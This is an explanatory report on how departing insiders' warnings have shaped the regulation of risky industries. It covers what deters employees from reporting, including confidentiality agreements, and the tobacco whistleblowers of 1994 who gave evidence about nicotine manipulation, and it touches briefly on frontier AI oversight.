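# How departing insiders' warnings have shaped the regulation of risky industries

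## What is an insider warning, and why do regulators depend on it?

An insider warning is a report by a current or former member of an organisation that its conduct or products are dangerous or unlawful. Scientists, engineers and executives have given such warnings about cigarettes, prescription drugs and nuclear reactors and, since 2024, about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some told only a supervisor. Others wrote to a government agency, testified before a legislature or gave documents to a newspaper, in some cases only after they had resigned or lost their jobs. Insiders' knowledge matters to regulators because an agency rarely sees a product as closely as the people who make it.

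### The gap between a company and its regulator

Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson wrote in *Seeking Truth for Power* that "information is the lifeblood of regulatory policy." An agency has to know current conditions, what might improve them and what each remedy would cost, and the firms it regulates hold much of that knowledge. The article opens with a 1950 Supreme Court decision that described an agency's investigative power as a power to get information from the people best able to give it and "most interested in not doing so". *Securing Truth for Power*, the working-paper version, explains why firms are reluctant. A firm cannot take back a fact once it has disclosed it, and the government can use that fact to impose costly rules on the whole sector, including the firm that disclosed it.

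An invented case shows how much more a company can know about a danger than its regulator. A company sells a home battery that stores solar power. The battery earns its safety certificate by surviving 500 charging cycles at 25 °C. The company's engineers also run 200 batteries through 1,000 cycles at 40 °C, and three catch fire at around the 900th cycle. No rule requires the company to report that result. A battery in a home goes through one cycle a day, and the oldest have been in use for a year, so the first house fires are about eighteen months away. If 4,000 customers keep the battery in a hot garage or loft, about 60 of those batteries would catch fire at the laboratory rate. Until the first fires, the regulator has a valid certificate and no complaints, and only the people who ran the test or read its results know about the risk.

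Real companies have held knowledge of this kind for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recounts that ExxonMobil researchers modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain. The report does not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but it concludes that frontier AI developers know more than anyone else about their own models' capabilities and risks. It lists whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public disclosure among the main ways to narrow this gap in knowledge.

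Some evidence about most products eventually gets out because customers complain, researchers run tests and competitors take the products apart. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a company uses an AI system only internally and customers never touch it. A regulator may also lack the power to demand records until it can show that the company falls under the law, which it would need those records to do. Under AIREA, a proposed US federal statute on advanced AI, a company could skip required government evaluation for years, and nobody would find out unless a whistleblower spoke up or the company released the system.

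Voluntary reporting does little to help. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most of them publicly acknowledge no such risks. The study notes that outsiders then cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that does not manage them, and that a company that does disclose gets little credit and may invite criticism.

An insider can fill only part of this gap. The insider has to recognise the problem, understand why a regulator would care about it, and accept a risk to his or her career even where the law offers protection. Agencies that rely on warnings still need inspectors because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, a warning reveals one problem but does not show the regulator the normal operations it would need to see to judge whether something is out of line.

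### Who counts as a whistleblower

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with direct knowledge of an organisation's conduct or products. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. This follows the definition researchers still use most, which Near and Miceli proposed in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They add that whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice themselves. An engineer who writes to the chief executive about battery fires after a manager ignored the test results is therefore a whistleblower, while a chief executive who hears of the fires and halts sales is doing the job.

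Scholars have disagreed about whether that letter should count. Some reserved the word for people who go outside the organisation. Near and Miceli included internal reports, partly because a report to anyone can threaten those responsible by showing that somebody knows and means to stop them. The wider usage suits the study of regulation better, because many people who go to a regulator told their employer first.

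Practices that are dangerous but legal are harder to classify. Near and Miceli wrote of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices", and they excluded employees who only suggest improvements to lawful practices they dislike. *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors* (Hersh, 2001) lists dangerous activities alongside illegal ones. The battery company has broken no rule, so a law that protected only reports of crime would leave its engineer unprotected. Some statutes protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" even where the company has broken no law. It is still hard to decide which warnings qualify when experts disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

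In discussions of such warnings, retaliation means dismissal, demotion, harassment, blacklisting or loss of pay that an employer imposes because someone raised a concern. A protected disclosure is a report whose content and recipient meet a statute's conditions, so that retaliation for it is unlawful. The engineer might be protected for sending test results to the regulator but not for sending the same results to a journalist. The reasonable belief standard protects someone who had good grounds for a concern, even if it proves mistaken. If the company's heat chamber turned out to run ten degrees too hot, the engineer would have been wrong about the danger but would still meet this standard.

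Contracts, however, can discourage insiders from speaking out. A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids disclosure of company information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals no secrets. An engineer who shows a reporter the test data breaches the first, while one who says only that the company is careless about fire may breach the second. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, risked liability under a non-disclosure agreement when he publicly described how it had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts him among the first and few technology whistleblowers to take that risk.

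### Who can receive a warning

The choice of recipient largely settles what can follow, since the powers of the possible recipients differ so much.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the fault quickly or pass the concern upwards | May have approved the decision, and controls the insider's job |
| Board of directors | Overrule management or order an inquiry | Gets most of its information from management |
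| Regulator | Demand records, inspect, fine, withdraw a licence | Can act only within its legal powers |
| Legislature | Hold hearings, summon witnesses, pass a law | Slow, and dependent on political attention |
| Court | Compel documents and testimony, award damages | Needs a party with a legal claim |
| Press | Publish, and so alert all the others | Cannot compel anyone to answer |

Insiders tend to move from internal to external recipients. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, the great majority of employees first tell someone inside and want no bad publicity for their employer. When the organisation punishes or discourages them, the practice they reported tends to get worse until somebody goes to the press or a government agency. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found the same outward movement in 30 cases between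 1978 and 2020. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to an outsider, and over 80 per cent made their last report to one.

That half looks too high compared with the "great majority" who start inside, probably because Beri and Baker drew their sample at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Someone whose manager resolves a concern within a week is unlikely to appear on those lists.

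### Exit, voice and what leaving changes

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the study of discontent its two standard terms, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means staying in touch with the organisation and trying to change it by complaint, argument or protest. In later reflections on his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) argued that hazards tend to bring out voice. Customers drift away if a food product loses its taste, but some of them speak up if it endangers their health. Speaking up normally takes time and trouble, but some people come to find the effort rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake.

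Voice also carries more information than exit. Hirschman contrasted its rich detail with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Three engineers who leave the battery company without a word tell the regulator nothing, and the company may learn little either. Hirschman noticed that when dissatisfied customers move among equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so it gets no sign that they are dissatisfied. Something similar could happen in an industry where uneasy staff move between rivals.

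A departing insider is someone who gives a warning when leaving an organization, or after leaving or being dismissed. Such a person combines exit with voice, Hirschman's terms for leaving an organization and speaking out about its problems. Hirschman pointed to a study, then in progress, of resignations from high office in Britain and the United States. The study examined whether those who resigned explained their dissent or left silently, and whether this affected their chances of returning to office. Speaking out also distinguishes a departing insider's warning from an ordinary job change.

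Once an insider has left, the company can no longer dismiss them, though it may still sue, give a bad reference or withhold money it owes. The former employee can speak without a manager's approval, but loses access to new evidence on the last day of work. If the battery engineer resigns in March and the company announces in May that it has changed the cell design, the engineer cannot check whether it has. The company can also blame the warning on a grudge, which Near and Miceli described as the "sour grapes" reading. And it may offer severance pay or other benefits in return for a confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that limits what the former employee can say.

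Scholars still dispute which of Hirschman's two responses, leaving or speaking up, carries more power. Some recent theorists hold that power comes only from being able to leave easily, which would suggest that companies fear losing scarce staff more than complaints. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that people with limited chances to leave are the ones who organise and speak up. His objection has some force for safety regulation because, although departures may frighten an employer into behaving better, an agency can act only on what somebody tells it.

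### How a warning can alter regulation

An insider's warning can lead to action most quickly when the regulator enforces existing rules. Suppose the battery company did have a legal duty to report fires in testing. The engineer's file would then prove a breach, and the regulator could order a recall without waiting for a new law. Evidence for enforcement has to be specific, with a date, a test, and the names of those who saw the results.

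If the company has complied with the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault, and a warning can lead to a new rule or statute. The regulator might raise the test temperature to 40 °C and the number of cycles to 1,000, or the legislature might require manufacturers to hand over the results of all their fire tests. Changing the rules takes longer and requires evidence that the problem extends beyond one bad company. Many other people will also have shaped the change by the time it becomes law.

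Litigation can open company files that no agency has seen. When an injured owner sues, the court can compel the company to produce its internal records, and an insider can tell the owner's lawyers which ones to request. Bommasani and colleagues observe that oversight tends to fall to the courts when other rules are unclear or undeveloped. They also note that tobacco litigation brought out the evidence only after decades of illness.

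A warning can also work on public opinion. Buyers stay away, voters write to their representatives, and politicians who had no interest in batteries begin to take one. The insider needs a story that people can follow and some credibility to tell it, while technical detail matters less. Public opinion seldom changes a regulation directly, but it makes the other three routes easier, so its effect is hard to measure.

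### Testing for influence

A new law can follow an insider's warning without being caused by it. Judging a warning's influence, whether in tobacco, medicines, nuclear power or AI, requires knowing what the insider disclosed, what regulators and the public already knew, what changed afterwards, and what else could explain the change.

Wylie disclosed that the profiles had been harvested and used to aim political advertising at people according to their psychology. The press had been examining Facebook's part in the 2016 US election since at least September 2017, six months before his account appeared. Katyal credits Wylie with triggering the series of federal inquiries that followed. Another explanation is that a company already under such scrutiny would have faced inquiries eventually. The sequence supports the view that Wylie gave investigators a subject and a date, but it is weaker support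 for crediting him with whatever privacy rules came later.

Judging a warning's effect requires particular care about what was already known, because an insider is often not the first to speak. In at least two thirds of the cases that Beri and Baker collected, the organisation had faced whistleblowers before. A later warning may still matter if it supplies documents where there had been only suspicion, or reaches someone with the power to act, but its effect then comes from the documents or the recipient rather than the news itself.

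Governments also adopt safety rules without an insider's warning. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in all new cars from 1968, after almost a decade of fact-finding and despite opposition from carmakers. Bommasani and colleagues mention no whistleblower in their account of this history. If an engineer had resigned from an American car company in 1966 and publicly warned about belts, we might be tempted today to credit that engineer with the requirement.

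Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, because failed warnings and unreported concerns seldom become public. A collection of famous cases can therefore show how a warning changed a regulation, but not how often warnings do so.

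## What keeps employees from raising safety concerns?

Unreported concerns leave no public trace, so the simplest way to learn about them is to ask employees. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries that included finance, consulting, advertising and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about something they considered important. Only about half of the 40 felt generally comfortable raising problems at work, and nearly a quarter said they did not. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were just as reluctant to mention it. A whole team can therefore know about a hazard without telling anyone who has the power to fix it.

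The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university, most of them fairly young, and they described events from memory. They had kept quiet mainly about everyday matters, such as an incompetent colleague or boss (37.5 per cent) or a badly run process (35 per cent). One in five mentioned an ethical or fairness issue, and physical danger was not a separate category. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people stay silent than of how many would stay silent about a battery that catches fire. If Hirschman is right that hazards prompt people to speak up, fewer would probably stay silent about such a danger, although a serious accusation can also harm the accuser more.

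### What happened to 30 people who spoke up

Beri and Baker studied 30 people who did report wrongdoing. They sampled two public lists, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and one from Wikipedia. They typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives. The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties who held a middle or senior job in an organisation of more than 10,000 people. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing, and only six of the 30 cases were about safety violations.

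Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27 to 37 per cent), followed by unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). Four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, made little difference to those of 23 to 40 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Erin Brockovich, who did not work for the utility she exposed, was among those helped. She earned $2.5 million from the settlement and became a clean-water campaigner.

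At least 87 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample had a moral motive, which fits what Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues heard from pharmaceutical whistleblowers. At least a third bore a grudge, so at least six had both motives. An employer therefore cannot show that a warning was insincere, let alone wrong, just by showing that the whistleblower had a grudge.

Most of these figures are ranges because public sources often lack the information to settle a question. Beri and Baker found clear evidence of retaliation in 17 of 30 cases and could not tell in three, so the share is between 57 per cent, if none of those three people suffered retaliation, and 67 per cent, if all of them did. Where only a minimum appears, as with moral motives, the unclear cases could raise the true share. The ranges do not allow for sampling error, which is large with so few cases. Even if the two lists represented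 all whistleblowers fairly, the rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

These figures do not represent whistleblowers in general, because a case has to be well known to get onto either list. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute largely to their sampling, since a named person makes a better news story. The sampling could have either raised or lowered the retaliation figure. A sacking attracts attention, which helps a case get onto the list, but the sample leaves out anyone whom retaliation silenced before their warning succeeded. Sympathetic press coverage may also have inflated the figure for moral motives, although the researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case.

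### Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone will act

Employees often come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) gave that name to the result, in which people throughout an organisation withhold what they know about potential problems. The article proposes a theory but does not test it. It traces the silence to senior managers who feel threatened by criticism, especially from below, and who assume that subordinates are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers seldom ask for bad news and tend to dismiss it when it comes. Staff notice this, discuss it with each other and stop reporting problems. As Morrison and Milliken wrote in *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the article, managers may then mistake the silence for consensus, so they see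 no reason to start asking.

Second-hand stories can make speaking up look more dangerous than it is. In one of Morrison and Milliken's examples, an employee disagrees with management and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues connect the two events and pass the story on, until people who have never seen a manager punish anyone believe that dissent ends careers. When a report is serious, however, the fear may not be much exaggerated, since many of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

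Between 43 and 83 per cent of those whistleblowers had feared retaliation before they reported. The range is wide because the sources left 12 cases unclear; people's fears were much harder to establish than their reasons for speaking up. Between 40 and 83 per cent had doubted that a report would lead to action, so the data cannot show which of the two deters more people. Milliken and colleagues found the two concerns about equally common among their 40 interviewees. Ten said that speaking up would make no difference, and nine feared losing a job or a promotion.

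All 30 of the whistleblowers went ahead with their reports, so the figures describe worries that people overcame. Because the sample contains only successful reports, it leaves out insiders who rightly doubted that anyone would act. The difference between fearing retaliation and expecting to be ignored matters for policy because a ban on retaliation does little for an engineer who expects no one to read the report.

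### Loyalty and social pressure

In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, employees worried at least as much about what coworkers would think of them as about punishment. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship they relied on, and 20 per cent did not want to upset or embarrass someone else. Most gave more than one reason. One consultant asked, "will I become an outcast in the family?", and said that promotion was not the issue.

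Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they hear an ordinary question in a meeting as an attempt to cause trouble. They start to leave that person out of discussions and help less willingly, which hurts the person's work and chance of promotion. Milliken and colleagues based this sequence on what interviewees expected to happen, and they describe it as speculative. If they are right, a warning can seriously damage an employee's career without any manager deciding to retaliate, and a court would have trouble finding an act to punish.

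Social pressure had held back 47 to 77 per cent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. Concern for the organisation clearly deterred only two of the 30 and clearly did not deter 25. Loyalty to particular people seems to restrain employees more than loyalty to an employer, though employees who put the company first may never have reported and so never have reached the lists. The battery engineer in the earlier example might feel no duty to protect the company's sales but still hesitate to expose the manager who approved the design, particularly if they have worked together for ten years.

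### Unspoken rules and uncertain evidence

Some employees keep quiet without feeling especially afraid. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at one large corporation, more than 230 of them according to Edmondson in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. She writes that employees at every level held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. A survey then checked whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and two further studies developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The answers helped predict who would stay silent even after the researchers accounted for other explanations. Reluctance to speak can feel less like fear than "a sense of inappropriateness", a phrase of theirs that appears in Ragan's *5 reasons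 employees keep their mouths shut*.

Employees may bring these beliefs with them to a job. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) measured them in four organisations and found that members of the same team were no more alike than other people, which suggested that the workplace had little influence. The beliefs also stayed steady when Glassenberg primed people to feel angry or afraid. The evidence is mixed, since the beliefs did not predict who would speak up in another of his experiments, and later research on more teams has found that colleagues can share them. If he is even partly right, people who learned long ago not to offer criticism will stay silent even when a new manager sincerely invites it.

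*Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) also examines one of the five beliefs, that a person needs solid data or a solution before speaking. This rule is sensible for a proposal to reorganise the stockroom, but for a safety hazard it can mean waiting until customers get hurt. The battery engineer has seen three fires in a test of 200 batteries, at a temperature that many homes never reach, and a colleague might reasonably say that three fires prove nothing yet. The engineer also has no idea how to redesign the cell.

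There is less direct evidence that uncertainty keeps employees quiet than that fear does, but one of Beri and Baker's figures suggests it may. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers in their sample knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing when they reported it. Few had seen only a fragment or suspected a danger they could not demonstrate. Uncertainty may have kept such people quiet, or they may have spoken up and failed, since a half-documented warning is easier to dismiss. The sample cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

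Inexperience makes it harder for employees to raise concerns they are unsure about. Nearly a third of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed said they kept quiet partly because they were new, young or junior. NYU Stern reports that Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan also linked silence to a sense of having little power, in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. A junior technician who watches the batteries burn may see the problem best but have the least confidence about raising it. Edmondson cites research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues in US manufacturing and service companies, which found that people with little confidence in what they knew were more willing to speak up where they felt safe.

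### Complicity

An insider who helped cause a danger has to confess to report it. Between 20 and 33 per cent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had taken some part in the wrongdoing, so complicity does not always keep people silent. It may sometimes encourage them to come forward, and the researchers mention the wish to clear one's name as a reason for doing so publicly. These cases do not show how many complicit employees stayed silent. Fear of any legal consequence, including prosecution, had deterred between 17 and 60 per cent of the sample, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion.

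Complicity in a safety problem is often less dramatic than in a fraud. A battery engineer may have signed a test summary that included the result at 25 °C but left out the one at 40 °C. This followed the certification rules at the time. After a fire, the signature would look like concealment, and the longer the engineer waits to speak, the harder the delay is to explain.

### Why an unenforceable contract still deters

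A confidentiality agreement can keep an employee quiet even when no court would enforce it against a report to the government. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this problem in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026). Its staff interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that advise whistleblowers, employers or Congress. Most of the specialists said agreements discourage reports when they are too broad or do not specify which reports an employee may still make. They thought courts would probably refuse to enforce the broadest agreements, but the employees who sign them may not know that.

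The effect depends on what an employee knows and what it costs to find out more. The battery engineer's contract forbids disclosure of any company information and mentions no exceptions, so the engineer assumes there are none. A lawyer could correct this mistake, but two of the organisations told GAO that legal fees alone can deter people. Even a well-advised engineer risks being sued, because a company can bring a case that it will eventually lose. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a lawsuit at one in ten and the cost of defending it at $200,000. The expected cost of reporting is then $20,000, with a small chance of financial ruin, and the engineer gains nothing personally.

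Employers have much less to lose than employees. Of the four agencies in the GAO report, only the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, takes direct action against companies for restrictive clauses. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that companies keep writing agreements they cannot enforce because the agreements still deter employees from speaking. Koch runs a group that supports AI whistleblowers, and the article advocates legislation, but its account of the incentives matches what the specialists told GAO.

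Contracts can also weaken an investigation that has already begun. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, told GAO that some people had declined to talk to them, or had said less than they might have, because of an agreement. Other agreements required people to tell the company if law enforcement contacted them. Some people talked only after giving that notice, which gave the company under investigation time to prepare its answers.

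GAO selected its interviewees for their experience, and several of them work on behalf of whistleblowers. Its report is good evidence that contracts keep some employees silent and of how this happens, but GAO did not measure how many employees are affected.

A sentence telling employees what they may still report would clear up much of the confusion. US law requires federal agencies to put one in their own agreements, but some have not. Government Executive (2026) reported that the National Security Agency's inspector general had examined five confidentiality agreements the agency had drafted. Four did not mention whistleblower protections, and the fifth lacked the current required wording. NRC OIG's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses*, an inspector general's review, found that the commission's agreements with its employees broke the same law and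 that it had not told longer-serving staff about their whistleblower rights.

### What changes when an insider leaves

Few of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers waited until they had left their jobs to report. At least 23 of the 30 (77 per cent) reported while still employed, and two or three of the other seven were never insiders, so at most five can have spoken only after leaving. But an insider who complains at work, loses the job and then goes to a newspaper becomes a departing insider partway through the case. Departing insiders may therefore be much more common at the end of a case than at the beginning, since 20 to 30 per cent of the sample suffered unjust dismissal and most final reports went outside the organisation. The paper doesn't report how many had left by the end.

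Employees may leave when problems go undiscussed. An accountant told Milliken and colleagues that pressure not to question how the firm did things had contributed to his leaving, and a woman at an internet consultancy recalled a problem that everyone knew about and nobody raised: "A lot of people quit." These were silent exits in Hirschman's sense. A company that discourages complaints may therefore end up with former employees who know about problems it has not fixed.

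Whether those people speak up later depends on which constraints end when they leave. None of these researchers compared the same people before and after departure, so the following classification is an inference from how each constraint works.

| Constraint | After the insider leaves |
|---|---|
| Dismissal, demotion or harassment at work | Ends |
| Blacklisting, bad references or a lawsuit | Continues, and may matter most during a job search |
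| Doubt that management will act | Matters less, though the insider may doubt regulators too |
| Loyalty and social pressure | Weakens, unless friends still work there or in the same industry |
| Uncertainty about the danger | Continues, and may grow without access to new data |
| Complicity | Continues |
| Confidentiality agreement | Usually continues, and the company may seek a non-disparagement agreement as well |

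Blacklisting may be the most serious of the risks that remain. One specialist told GAO that some people expect some retaliation from their employer but are more afraid of never working in their field again. Resigning does not remove that fear, which is likely to be strongest in a small industry, where the next employer's managers may know the last one's.

Former staff can also remain financially tied to a company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that shares make up a large part of the pay at many leading AI companies. Most of these shares are hard to sell, and staff often have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. A researcher who resigns gives up the salary but may still have most of their savings in the company's shares. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, showed how a company could use that dependence to obtain a promise of silence.

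## How did former tobacco insiders change the regulation of cigarettes?

Scientists had shown that smoking kills long before any tobacco insider spoke out. Investigating Power, a history of American investigative journalism, lists five studies from 1950 alone that linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US surgeon general confirmed the link in 1964. Thirty years later, still no federal agency controlled what companies put in cigarettes.

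Four former insiders came forward in the mid-1990s. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele had studied nicotine at Philip Morris, the largest US tobacco company. Merrell Williams had worked on legal files for Brown & Williamson, the third largest, and Jeffrey Wigand had run that company's research department. Their evidence concerned what the companies had learned about nicotine's effect on the brain and how they had used that knowledge. It added little to what the public already knew about cancer.

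### Why the regulator needed proof of intent

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, which US law defines to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". David Kessler led the agency from 1990 to 1997. In *Written Direct Testimony David Kessler* (2004), he explained that this definition required his staff to establish that nicotine acts on the body and to find out whether cigarette companies intended it to.

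Alexander Spears of Lorillard, another large manufacturer, gave the companies' answer to Congress in March 1994, saying that nicotine levels simply follow tar levels, according to the Congressional Record (1995). If he was right, nicotine was a natural part of burning tobacco and nobody had chosen the dose. But if companies set the dose because smokers craved nicotine, a cigarette looked much more like a device for delivering a drug. A government laboratory can measure the nicotine in a cigarette, but finding out why it is there requires company papers or staff.

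The FDA was already pursuing this question when the first insiders testified, and most of the important disclosures came within four months.

| Date in 1994 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February | The FDA announces that it will consider regulating cigarettes |
| 28 February | ABC News reports that companies manipulate nicotine levels |
| 25 March | Kessler tells a House subcommittee about the FDA's evidence, including an unpublished study by DeNoble |
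| 31 March | Henry Waxman, the subcommittee's chairman, releases the study |
| 14 April | The heads of seven tobacco companies testify that they do not believe nicotine is addictive |
| 28 April | DeNoble testifies |
| May | Williams's documents reach Waxman, and Mississippi sues 13 tobacco companies |
| 21 June | Kessler describes a high-nicotine tobacco that Brown & Williamson had developed |

### DeNoble, Mele and the rats

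Philip Morris hired DeNoble in 1980 to help find a nicotine substitute that would have a rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. He later described the work under oath in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*. He first needed a good measure of how rewarding nicotine itself was. He and his colleague Mele ran a tube into a vein of each rat and put the animal in a chamber with two levers, only one of which delivered nicotine. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage their rats, so it was unclear whether the animals were pressing for the nicotine or the food. DeNoble's team gave each dose over three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen, and the rats kept pressing for nicotine without any food.

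The team then gave the rats one of two blocking drugs. Rats on mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine in the brain, stopped taking nicotine, while rats on hexamethonium, which blocks it only in the rest of the body, continued. The rats were therefore pressing the lever for nicotine's effect on the brain.

DeNoble did not claim that rats giving themselves nicotine proved it was addictive. They worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and their behaviour did not change when the team took the nicotine away. Philip Morris encouraged him to publish only that last result. Even so, a drug that animals choose to give themselves has one of the main marks of an addictive substance. When a company lawyer toured the laboratory in 1983, DeNoble told him that the government's drug abuse institute would use exactly the same test.

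In an experiment more relevant to cigarette design, DeNoble's team found that rats would keep pressing a lever for a combination of nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, even when the dose of each was too weak to have that effect alone. Executives in New York asked which ratio worked best. A colleague then found that he could predict a brand's sales from its levels of the two chemicals. DeNoble's account is evidence that the executives were interested in these findings, but he did not know whether the company ever used them in a cigarette it sold.

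In 1983, managers made DeNoble withdraw the lever study after the journal *Psychopharmacology* had accepted it. On 5 April 1984 they closed the laboratory and told him to kill the animals, saying that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He and Mele sent the paper to the journal again in 1986 without permission, because they thought it contained no product secret, only results the company disliked. DeNoble, whose confidentiality agreement had no end date, withdrew it again after a company lawyer threatened "action".

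FDA investigators reached DeNoble in about February 1994, and he told them about the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994) reported that Kessler had disclosed the existence of DeNoble's study at the March hearing and that Waxman had then handed out copies. Philip Morris could no longer keep the paper secret, because the journal had received it and DeNoble had sent a draft to a friend for comment. The company released both men from their agreements in April, and DeNoble testified at the end of the month.

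By then scientists could learn little from the lever study, because the surgeon general had declared nicotine addictive in 1988. It would have mattered more in 1983. Experts quoted in the Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine* said it would have been the first and best of its kind, although DeNoble knew of at least three earlier studies of rats taking nicotine. In 1994 Congress learned that Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, had held this evidence for a decade and kept it out of print. The company denied suppressing anything and pointed out that it had never sought an injunction, but this is a weak defence because a threatening letter had been enough to stop publication.

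### Williams and the Cigarette Papers

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that defended Brown & Williamson. *Inside the Tobacco Deal* (Bergman and Docherty, 1998), a television documentary, describes how he began copying the company's files in 1988 and eventually took about 4,000 pages. He spent several years trying to give them away. Anti-smoking campaigners were afraid to take them, and a lawyer in Ralph Nader's consumer organisation could not find anyone to represent him for free. Brown & Williamson and its lawyers sued him, and a Kentucky court ordered him to keep quiet.

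In 1994 Williams met Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer who had grown rich by suing asbestos companies and was preparing the state's case against tobacco. Scruggs and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, took the papers to Waxman's office in Washington. Excerpts soon appeared in *The New York Times*. Someone using the name "Mr. Butts" also sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California.

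In a 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Shortly before the memo became public, the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had told Congress the opposite. Other papers dealt with concealing research. *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996) describes how company lawyers planned to ship sensitive research abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, and to tell staff they were only clearing out "deadwood".

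Brown & Williamson sued the University of California over the papers and lost. In July 1995 the university put them on the internet, and Glantz and his colleagues later published an analysis of them, *The Cigarette Papers*. The ruling mattered because the papers came from lawyers' files, which a company can normally keep out of a trial. Keeping these out became much harder once anyone with a computer could read them, and courts eventually admitted them as evidence.

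Williams would have made a poor witness. He had taken the papers without permission, asked for money over the distress they had caused him, and accepted a house, a car and a boat from Scruggs, who called them loans. This did little to discredit the documents, because people could read what Yeaman wrote for themselves. The company had also more or less confirmed that the papers were real by suing to recover them.

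### Y1 and the control of nicotine

In the late 1970s Brown & Williamson began developing a high-nicotine tobacco plant called Y1. Its leaf contained about 6.5 per cent nicotine, roughly twice the usual 3.2 to 3.5 per cent. FDA investigators found a Brazilian patent describing such a plant and traced it to the company. Kessler told Congress about the project on 21 June 1994. The Roanoke Times' *High-Octane Tobacco Bred* (1994) described his testimony as an explicit rejection of the industry's claim that it did not manipulate nicotine.

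Brown & Williamson admitted using Y1 but said the cigarettes delivered essentially the same nicotine as the ones they replaced. Both statements could be true. If a fifth of the tobacco in a cigarette is Y1 and the rest is ordinary leaf at 3.3 per cent nicotine, the blend contains about 3.9 per cent. A filter that lets through 16 per cent less smoke would then give the smoker 16 per cent less tar and the same nicotine as before.

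A company that accepted whatever nicotine came with the tar would have had no use for such a plant. By offering this defence, Brown & Williamson conceded that it had chosen a nicotine level and found a way to maintain it as tar fell, which was close to what the FDA needed to prove. The company had long been interested in this. Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns II* quotes a 1963 memo in which a company researcher described a programme to obtain "by genetic means, any level of nicotine desired".

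DNA Plant Technology, a biotechnology firm that had worked on the Y1 plant, complained that Kessler had distorted its role, according to BioCentury's *DNAP Contests Kessler's Accusations* (1994). In 1998 the firm pleaded guilty to conspiring to export tobacco seed without a permit. The plea confirmed that seeds had left the country illegally, but did not establish why the tobacco company wanted more nicotine.

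### Wigand's evidence and the effort to stop it

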